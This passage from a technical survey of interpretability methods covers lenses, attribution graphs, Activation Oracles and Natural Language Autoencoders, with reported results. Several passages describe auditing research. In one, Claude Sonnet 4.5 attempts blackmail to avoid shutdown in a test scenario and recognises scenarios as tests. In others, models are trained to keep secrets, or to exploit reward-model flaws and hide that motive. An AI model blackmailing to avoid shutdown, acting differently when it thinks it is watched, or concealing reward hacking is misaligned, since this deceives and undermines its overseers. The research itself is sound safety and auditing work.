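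Nanda points out that much of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from including later positions. Versions restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in these tests. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model may already have retrieved "basketball" at "Jordan", even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that also includes later positions has a better chance of finding it.

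The ranking reverses if the goal is to predict the model's output. The tuned lens predicts it best at every depth, and the J-lens predicts it worst through most of the model. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding how early an answer can be predicted, while the J-lens is better for finding the steps that lead to it.

The J-lens also takes fairly little compute. It outperformed the logit and tuned lenses when fitted on as few as ten texts, though each text requires one backward pass for every dimension of the hidden state. After fitting, reading a hidden state requires one matrix multiplication and a pass through the output head.

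### Which layers are readable

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives useful readings from about layer 38 to layer 92. Its top tokens are mostly noise in earlier layers, and in later layers they switch to the token the model is about to produce. For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens showed "orange" in several layers, but in the last ones it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

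The middle steps of a calculation can appear in order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

The limits of the band are based partly on statistics about the J-lens itself, such as the tendency of the same top word to persist across neighbouring positions within the band. An unreadable early layer could therefore reflect a failure of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues looked for an independent sign that something changes near layer 38. They blended the embeddings of two countries and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". As they changed the proportions, the hidden state in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

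This suggests that the model settles on an interpretation at about that depth, but a better lens might still read something from earlier layers. The boundaries also differ between models, and the transition is more gradual in some, so the range of 38% to 92% may not apply to other models.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the readable content of these layers to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a limited store of information that many brain processes can use. The words that the lens finds help explain a prediction only if the model uses them.

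### Swapping the middle step

The J-lens gives every token a direction in the space of hidden states. To test whether the model uses "spider", Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of the hidden state lies along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then exchange the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

V contains the two directions, c contains the original amount of each, and c′ contains the same amounts swapped. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same. Making this swap at every position changes the answer to the spider prompt from "8" to "6".

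One experiment used 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step. Swapping that step for a random alternative of the same type produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the logit-lens and tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often. Successful swaps are stronger evidence than probe accuracy because the answer changes to one that follows from the new middle step.

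The swap might instead change the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" partly overlaps with the direction for "8". If so, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. The overlap may therefore explain some successful swaps, but is unlikely to explain most of them.

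Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than the rest of the hidden state. They found a direction for each middle step without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply that step. They then split this direction into a part made up of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the J-lens part fixed in later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer on 6% of prompts.

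The swaps work much better for some kinds of concept than others. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. In the full experiment, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words, and in 76 of 192 overall. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total number of successes to 101. The failures were concentrated where the J-lens had found little of the original concept in the hidden state. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for number words.

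### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Even within the readable layers, a word at the top of the list may have no effect on the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model had to name it, answer a question that depended on it or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the wrong language and changed its choice of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

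An explanation based only on the J-lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them in roughly the right place, so it must keep track of their length. Yet the J-lens showed almost no numbers during this task, and swapping the number directions did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same kind of swap changed the answer.

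This limitation affects tasks like the film-review example. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position in the middle layers, except those for words among the model's ten most likely outputs. Accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero under the strongest version of this removal, but sentiment classification hardly changed. So the J-lens can reveal a hidden step in a chain of facts, but the model may not need a readable middle step to classify "gorgeous movie".

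Anthropic also uses the J-lens to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 has the means to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. While the model was still reading the scenario's emails, the J-lens returned "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that it recognised the scenario as artificial. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without intervention, and in 13 when Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words. With those directions removed, the share of runs in which it described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%.

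Nanda cautions that the intervention might work partly by stopping the model from writing words such as "test". A model that has written "this is a test" is likely to act differently afterwards, so the change in behaviour might not come from its unwritten reasoning. The spider swap avoids this problem because the model answers immediately.

Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens directions are active at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, caution that several of the words the J-lens shows may describe different aspects of a single idea. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". A user could mistake such associations for separate steps. The tests with known middle steps don't measure this risk, because the researchers knew which word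 to look for. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends using the J-lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to check them.

### IG-Lens: dividing a probability among layers

A lens gives a separate reading at each layer, and these readings don't sum to a meaningful total. Ferrando and colleagues split the final logit into terms that sum to it, but because of the softmax function, those terms aren't shares of the probability. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the probability directly.

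Let f(h) be the probability that the logit lens gives to the predicted token when it reads the hidden state h. Nguyen chooses several layers and starts from a baseline h₀, the average hidden state over the positions in the text. The contribution of the j-th chosen layer is the integrated gradient of f along the straight line from the previous hidden state to the new one:

IGⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(hⱼ₋₁ + α(hⱼ − hⱼ₋₁)) · (hⱼ − hⱼ₋₁) dα = f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁)

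The second equality holds because adding up all the small changes in f along a line gives the total change between its ends. When we add the contributions of all k chosen layers, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(f(h₁) − f(h₀)) + (f(h₂) − f(h₁)) + … + (f(hₖ) − f(hₖ₋₁)) = f(hₖ) − f(h₀)

Only the final probability and the baseline probability remain. In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B answers a question about the capital of Vietnam. The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi", and the table shows the contributions to the probability of "anoi".

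| Chosen layer (of 16) | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 13 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| 14 | 0.180 | 0.220 |
| 15 | 0.190 | 0.410 |
| 16 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

Since the baseline probability here is almost zero, the running total at each layer is the logit lens's probability at that layer. IG-Lens in effect subtracts each layer's probability from the next layer's, and its standard version doesn't need gradients.

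The exact sum is therefore weak evidence about causes. If we replaced the hidden states after layers 12 to 15 with states from an unrelated text, but kept the baseline and the final state, the individual contributions would change. They would still add up to the same total, because the total is always the final value minus the baseline.

A contribution also doesn't measure a layer's full effect. If layer 5 retrieved the fact that Hanoi is the capital, but in a form that the output head couldn't read, a later layer that only translated the fact into readable form would get all the credit. Nguyen acknowledges that the method leaves out effects that pass through later layers, and describes it as measuring when a prediction becomes readable.

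The contributions also depend on which layers the user chooses. The figure for layer 12 covers everything from the baseline to layer 12, including the effects of the eleven layers before it. Layer 12's score of 0.959 for the word "capital" in the same answer therefore doesn't mean that this layer alone contributed nearly everything.

Nguyen proposes a test that could show whether the contributions have any causal meaning, but has not yet run it. If IG-Lens shows that most of a token's probability appears at a certain layer, disabling that layer should reduce the probability more than disabling a layer with a small contribution.

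### Do different models agree at the same depth?

Lenses need a model's weights, so *Surrogate Fidelity* is also relevant to whether a lens reading from an open model can stand in for one from a closed model. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the researchers measured how far each model favoured one answer over the other, and how much this changed when they deleted a sentence. They report agreement between models as r², the share of the variation in one model's results explained by a straight-line relationship with another's.

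The researchers repeated both measurements at every layer of ten pairs of open models, using the logit lens. Agreement on both predictions and attributions was low in the early layers and began to rise about halfway through the models. In the later layers, the models agreed more about the answer than about which sentences mattered. As a control, the researchers compared the models' preferences between random pairs of words, such as "fun" and "new", and agreement on these fell with depth. The rise therefore seems specific to the task. The low agreement in early layers is harder to interpret because the logit lens is least reliable there.

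The researchers compared the final outputs of eleven models, including closed ones. The gap between predictions and attributions depends heavily on which questions they included.

| Questions | Median agreement in predictions | Median agreement in attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
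| Correct answer is "false", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When all questions are pooled, two models can reach a high r² just by both favouring "true" on one group of questions and "false" on the other. Among questions that have the same answer and that both models get right, only the models' confidence varies, and they agree little about that. They agree more about which sentences mattered. This weakens the paper's main finding that models often agree on answers but disagree on reasons.

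Models with similar internal processes did not necessarily have similar reasons for their answers either. Average attention weights agreed closely between open models (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence changed the last hidden state by a similar amount in different models (0.843), but the direction of the change relative to the two answers agreed much less (0.201). A lens that works well on an open model may therefore give a misleading account of a closed one.

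### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses return only single tokens. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed "black" but not "blackmail", and for a question that depended on photosynthesis it showed "phot". Adding the directions for the separate tokens doesn't solve the problem, since "black hole" and "hole black" would have the same sum.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for words longer than one token. They had Claude write short passages that each lead up to a given word and stop just before it. To get a direction for the whole word, they average the model's hidden states at the end of these passages, subtract the average for all words, and adjust for directions in which hidden states generally vary a lot. Replacing the "Tchaikovsky" direction with the "Beethoven" direction changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian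 to German. This was impossible using only the first token of each name.

The template lens worked about as well for long words as for short ones, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. But the template lens needs a few hundred runs of the model for every word, and someone has to choose the words in advance. Because it learns from what comes next, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does. The paper's oracle lens takes more compute, but it needs no word list and returns short phrases, a step towards describing hidden states in sentences.

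Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid a fixed list by having the model suggest candidates. In one of their prompts, Llama 3.1 8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated middle step is "black hole". Their method, Concept Lens, works in two stages:

1. **Propose.** It takes tokens from the J-lens list, where "black" ranks eighth, and asks the model to complete each one as a concept that fits the prompt.
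2. **Score.** It places each candidate in a fixed text that asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with an unrelated fact about Paris. It derives a direction for the concept from the hidden states during that fact, converts it to the layer under study and compares it with the original hidden state.

"Black hole" ranks first in this example. In tests on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts for each model, Concept Lens ranked the right concept among the top ten in an average of 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and 54.5% with R-lens, another single-token lens from 2026. The template lens did so in 21.7% of cases.

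The main difficulty is finding the right candidate. When the researchers added the correct concept to the list themselves, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. As in the J-lens tests, a concept counted as found if it reached the top ten at any of the middle layers, which makes success easier.

The first stage also gives the model the original prompt. Given the correct first token, the model completed the concept correctly in 89.9% of cases, but it could have done so by solving the question again from the prompt. A fitting suggestion is therefore no evidence that the original hidden state contained the concept. That evidence has to come from the scoring stage, which doesn't use the suggestion's probability, and from interventions. Gong and colleagues found that swapping the concept directions moved the models' answers towards ones matching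 the new concepts.

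## Attribution graphs: linking features across layers to the next word

A lens can show that "spider" is readable at some layer, but not which words led to it or what later layers did with it. Researchers build attribution graphs to show both. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version described here. Each graph explains one predicted word. The input tokens are at one end, the word's logit is at the other, and labelled nodes between them represent the steps the model took.

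### Why single dimensions are hard to read

Individual numbers in a hidden state and individual neurons in a feed-forward network are poor choices for these nodes, because most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the model uses them for three concepts.

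| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| "Texas" | (1, 0) |
| "capital" | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| "basketball" | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If the first number is −0.5, the active concept could be "capital" or "basketball". Sparse dictionary methods therefore look for directions instead of single numbers. They learn a long list of directions, called features, and write each vector as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its activation, which is zero or positive. A penalty during training keeps most activations at zero. Without it, the answer would often be ambiguous. The vector (0.5, 0.87) is one unit of "Texas" plus one of "capital", but it is also two units of each plus one of "basketball". The penalty favours the first description.

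Sparse autoencoders apply this method to hidden states and show what a hidden state contains, but not how the model computed it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that one autoencoder feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing the feature back through these neurons gives either an unmanageably large circuit or one that mixes general behaviour with the details of a single input. Their alternative, the transcoder, learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input using only a few active features, which then replace the neurons in the circuit.

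### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer's feed-forward network. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, which covers all of them together. At layer l, it reads the residual stream x(l) and computes the activations

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. These features help to reconstruct the feed-forward output of their own layer and of every later one, so the reconstruction at layer l adds up contributions from all layers k up to l:

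ŷ(l) = Σₖ W_dec(k→l) a(k)

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(l) and the real output, summed over the layers, while the penalty keeps the features sparse.

Models often strengthen the same information layer after layer, which separate transcoders for each layer show as repeated features. A cross-layer transcoder removes this repetition by letting each feature write to many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

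The disadvantage of a cross-layer transcoder is its size. For a 32-layer model, it needs 528 output matrices, whereas separate transcoders need 32 in total. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 data-centre chip. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that this difficulty partly explains why few studies have used them.

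Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest versions averaged 88 active features per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

### The replacement model and its errors

Replacing a model's feed-forward networks with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, because easier tokens would have provided little information.

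*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The study used its own prompts, so the higher figure doesn't show how much replacement models have improved. Users need to measure agreement on the model and task they want to explain.

A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention weights and normalisation factors. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the reconstruction. The corrected model, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

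### Building and pruning the graph

The graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. An edge from feature s to node t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every direct route from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. Because the attention weights are fixed, as in DecompX, these effects are linear and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

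Here is an invented graph for the prediction "Austin". "Say Austin" is a feature that raises the logit of that word.

| Receiving node | From "Texas" | From "say a capital" | From "say Austin" | From an error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say Austin" feature | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |
| "Austin" logit | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to "say Austin", the edge between them is 2 × 1.5 = 3. To rank nodes by influence, Ameisen and colleagues divide each edge's absolute value by the total for the receiving node, multiply these shares along each route to the output, and add up the routes. "Texas" supplies 2/10 of the logit's input directly. It also supplies 3/6 of the input to "say Austin", which in turn supplies 6/10 of the logit's input, so the influence of "Texas" is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The error term supplies 1/6 of the input to "say Austin",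 so its influence is 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1.

Error terms have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them. If the other features in this example get all their input from words, 90% of the influence starts at words and 10% at the error term. Ameisen and colleagues call the share that starts at words the replacement score. For one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61, so error terms were the source of the other 39% of the influence. With separate transcoders for each layer, error terms were the source of 63% for the same prompt.

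Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This removes roughly nine in ten nodes. Because the calculation uses absolute values, some of the remaining nodes may have made the predicted word less likely.

People then label the features by reading texts that activate them, and group features that play similar roles.

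### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas or memorised a link between the two cities.

The graph contains evidence of both an indirect path through "Texas" and a direct path to "Austin". "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote the name of some capital. The "Texas" and capital-promoting features then feed into "say Austin". Other edges run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

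The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives words that are not capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

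They found the California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The last result is the most convincing, for the same reason that the swap of "spider" for "ant" was convincing.

Some of the other results were almost certain in advance, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the feed-forward outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer during these interventions. Within those layers, the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They often had to push a feature well below zero to change the answer, which suggests that the features they had found were only part of the mechanism.

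The Dallas example is also a hand-picked success. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that the model can reason in two steps without writing them down, but not how often it does.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 prompts, removing every feature in each graph in turn. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Longer chains are less reliable. When the researchers disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but became less similar over further layers. Because these tests changed features rather than words, their results can't be compared with the deletion scores of occlusion or LIME.

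### What fixed attention leaves out

Like DecompX, an attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to the position it took the information from. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly because it affects where the heads attend.

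In other cases, the graph lacks the part that would explain the answer. When asked in which of three years the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chooses option B. The graph traces the answer to the "B" beside 1945 but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions. If the vector at the attending position is a sum of features aᵢuᵢ and the vector at the other position is a sum of features bⱼvⱼ, then

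score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

where W is the head's learned matrix. Each term belongs to one pair of features, apart from some terms for biases and errors. In the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features at option B, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice. Moving these features to other options changed the model's answer.

In a second example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The researchers removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" from the attention calculation of only 3% to 10% of the heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead.

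This extension uses sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders, so it loses one of the original method's strengths. Effects that pass through feed-forward networks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The scores also don't fully explain attention, because positions compete in the softmax and a head may attend to one word only because the others scored lower. In continuing research on this problem, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which heads compare positions into a few readable parts, and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting individual heads.

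### Same output, different steps

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs through different intermediate steps than the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of this in the Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders for each layer, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph was simpler and did not show this reinforcement. If the reinforcement does occur in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model reached the answer.

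*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes gave very different explanations of the same behaviour.

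This failure hides intermediate steps, so it doesn't explain why the "Texas" step appeared in the Dallas graph. But the graph's direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be a real shortcut in Claude or a product of the transcoder. A high replacement score would not show that the shortcut is real, because a graph of false shortcuts would also score well if it had few error terms.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, who had reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, reviewed the method in a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Another difficulty they raise is that attribution graphs for addition don't match other research, which suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead show many separate features that work like entries in a lookup table, such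 as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many cases, the graphs contain too many error terms to trace the important steps.

Graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. When the model makes up an answer about a familiar name, the cause may be that these features were inactive, but a standard graph doesn't include them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

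### Who names the features?

People choose the labels and groups, and *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) argues that labelling features from example texts is subjective and often inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, at first mistook a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for a feature for sums that end in 5. They could correct the mistake because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers, but no one can test every possible example of a concept like "harmful request".

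A label can also make a feature seem more general than it is. Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. Grouping several narrow features under the label "say 'during'" makes a graph easier to read, but the researchers chose which features to group. They say they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results, but the groups may still omit features that matter.

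The features depend partly on chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features stay the same, though broader groups of features are more stable.

A feature with a clear label isn't necessarily important either. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must work out who received an object. Fifteen features responded very strongly to one particular name. With all of them removed, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts, and the most selective features tended to have weaker effects.

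Newer tools have made the graphs easier to produce. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *Circuit-Tracer*, a free library for building the graphs and testing them with interventions, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) helps users train their own cross-layer transcoders. Interpreting the graphs is harder to automate. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically to reduce labelling work, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to models that process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

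## Activation Oracles and Natural Language Autoencoders: describing hidden states in sentences

A lens returns words or short phrases, and people must name the sparse features in an attribution graph. Two newer methods produce sentences by giving a hidden state to a language model trained to describe hidden states. An Activation Oracle answers questions about hidden states, while a Natural Language Autoencoder writes a description without needing a question. Neither method scores the words of the input. Researchers use them to find out what a model has inferred, or is concealing, at a particular point in a text.

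### Asking an Activation Oracle a question

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extend an earlier method called Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about hidden states. Their version works as follows:

1. Run the model under study on a text and save its hidden states at one or more token positions after a chosen layer.
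2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved hidden state, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved hidden state to the oracle's own hidden state at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If v is the saved hidden state and h is the oracle's own, the addition is

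h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Only the direction of v matters, because the formula rescales v to the length of h. If v is (3, 4) and h has a length of 10, the oracle adds (6, 8).

The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about sentiment or grammar, and requests to predict the words just before or after the saved positions. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one H100 chip.

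In one demonstration, the model under study played Taboo, helping the user guess the word "tree" without writing it. The oracle used the hidden state at the start of the model's reply to identify the aim of the game and the secret word.

### Checking a description by rebuilding the hidden state

An oracle's training requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two fine-tuned copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector. Training minimises the distance between this vector and the original hidden state:

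loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the hidden state, scaled to a length of 1, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's vector. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the autoencoder's error is 0.24, FVE is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

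This objective does not require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction worsened only slightly, so most of the useful information lies in the ordinary meaning of the text.

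In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description included "A hopping, hungry rabbit". The model then ended the second line with "rabbit".

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by intervention. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

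That edit could have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention any particular number. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

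### Which layers the two methods read

Karvonen and colleagues train their oracles on hidden states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, but each question concerns a single layer. Most of their tests use the layer at 50%. Accuracy on simple classification questions was similar from 25% to 75% depth, including at two depths left out of training, but much lower in the first tenth of the model. On tests of uncovering secrets, 50% depth worked better than 75%.

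That preference does not hold for every model. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, found that Taboo words were easiest to recover at 25% depth in Gemma 2 9B and at 75% in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.6-27B. For Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% at 75% depth and 6% at 50%. They could choose the best layer because they knew the secret words, but an auditor who doesn't know them could easily pick a layer where the oracle almost always fails.

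A Natural Language Autoencoder reads only the layer it was trained on, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. Reading another layer requires training another autoencoder. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Neither Activation Oracles nor Natural Language Autoencoders combine several layers in one description.

### Secrets, hidden motives and suspected tests

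Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. On Taboo, where the secret was a word, the oracle named it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Another method uses only the model's output, having the model continue a text that begins with words such as "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on only two of the three kinds of secret.

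Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. When it answered one message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

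Anthropic also ran a more systematic test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and concealed this. An AI agent had to discover the motive. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect the model's odd behaviours to the motive. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

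The choice of layer mattered here too. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that linked them.

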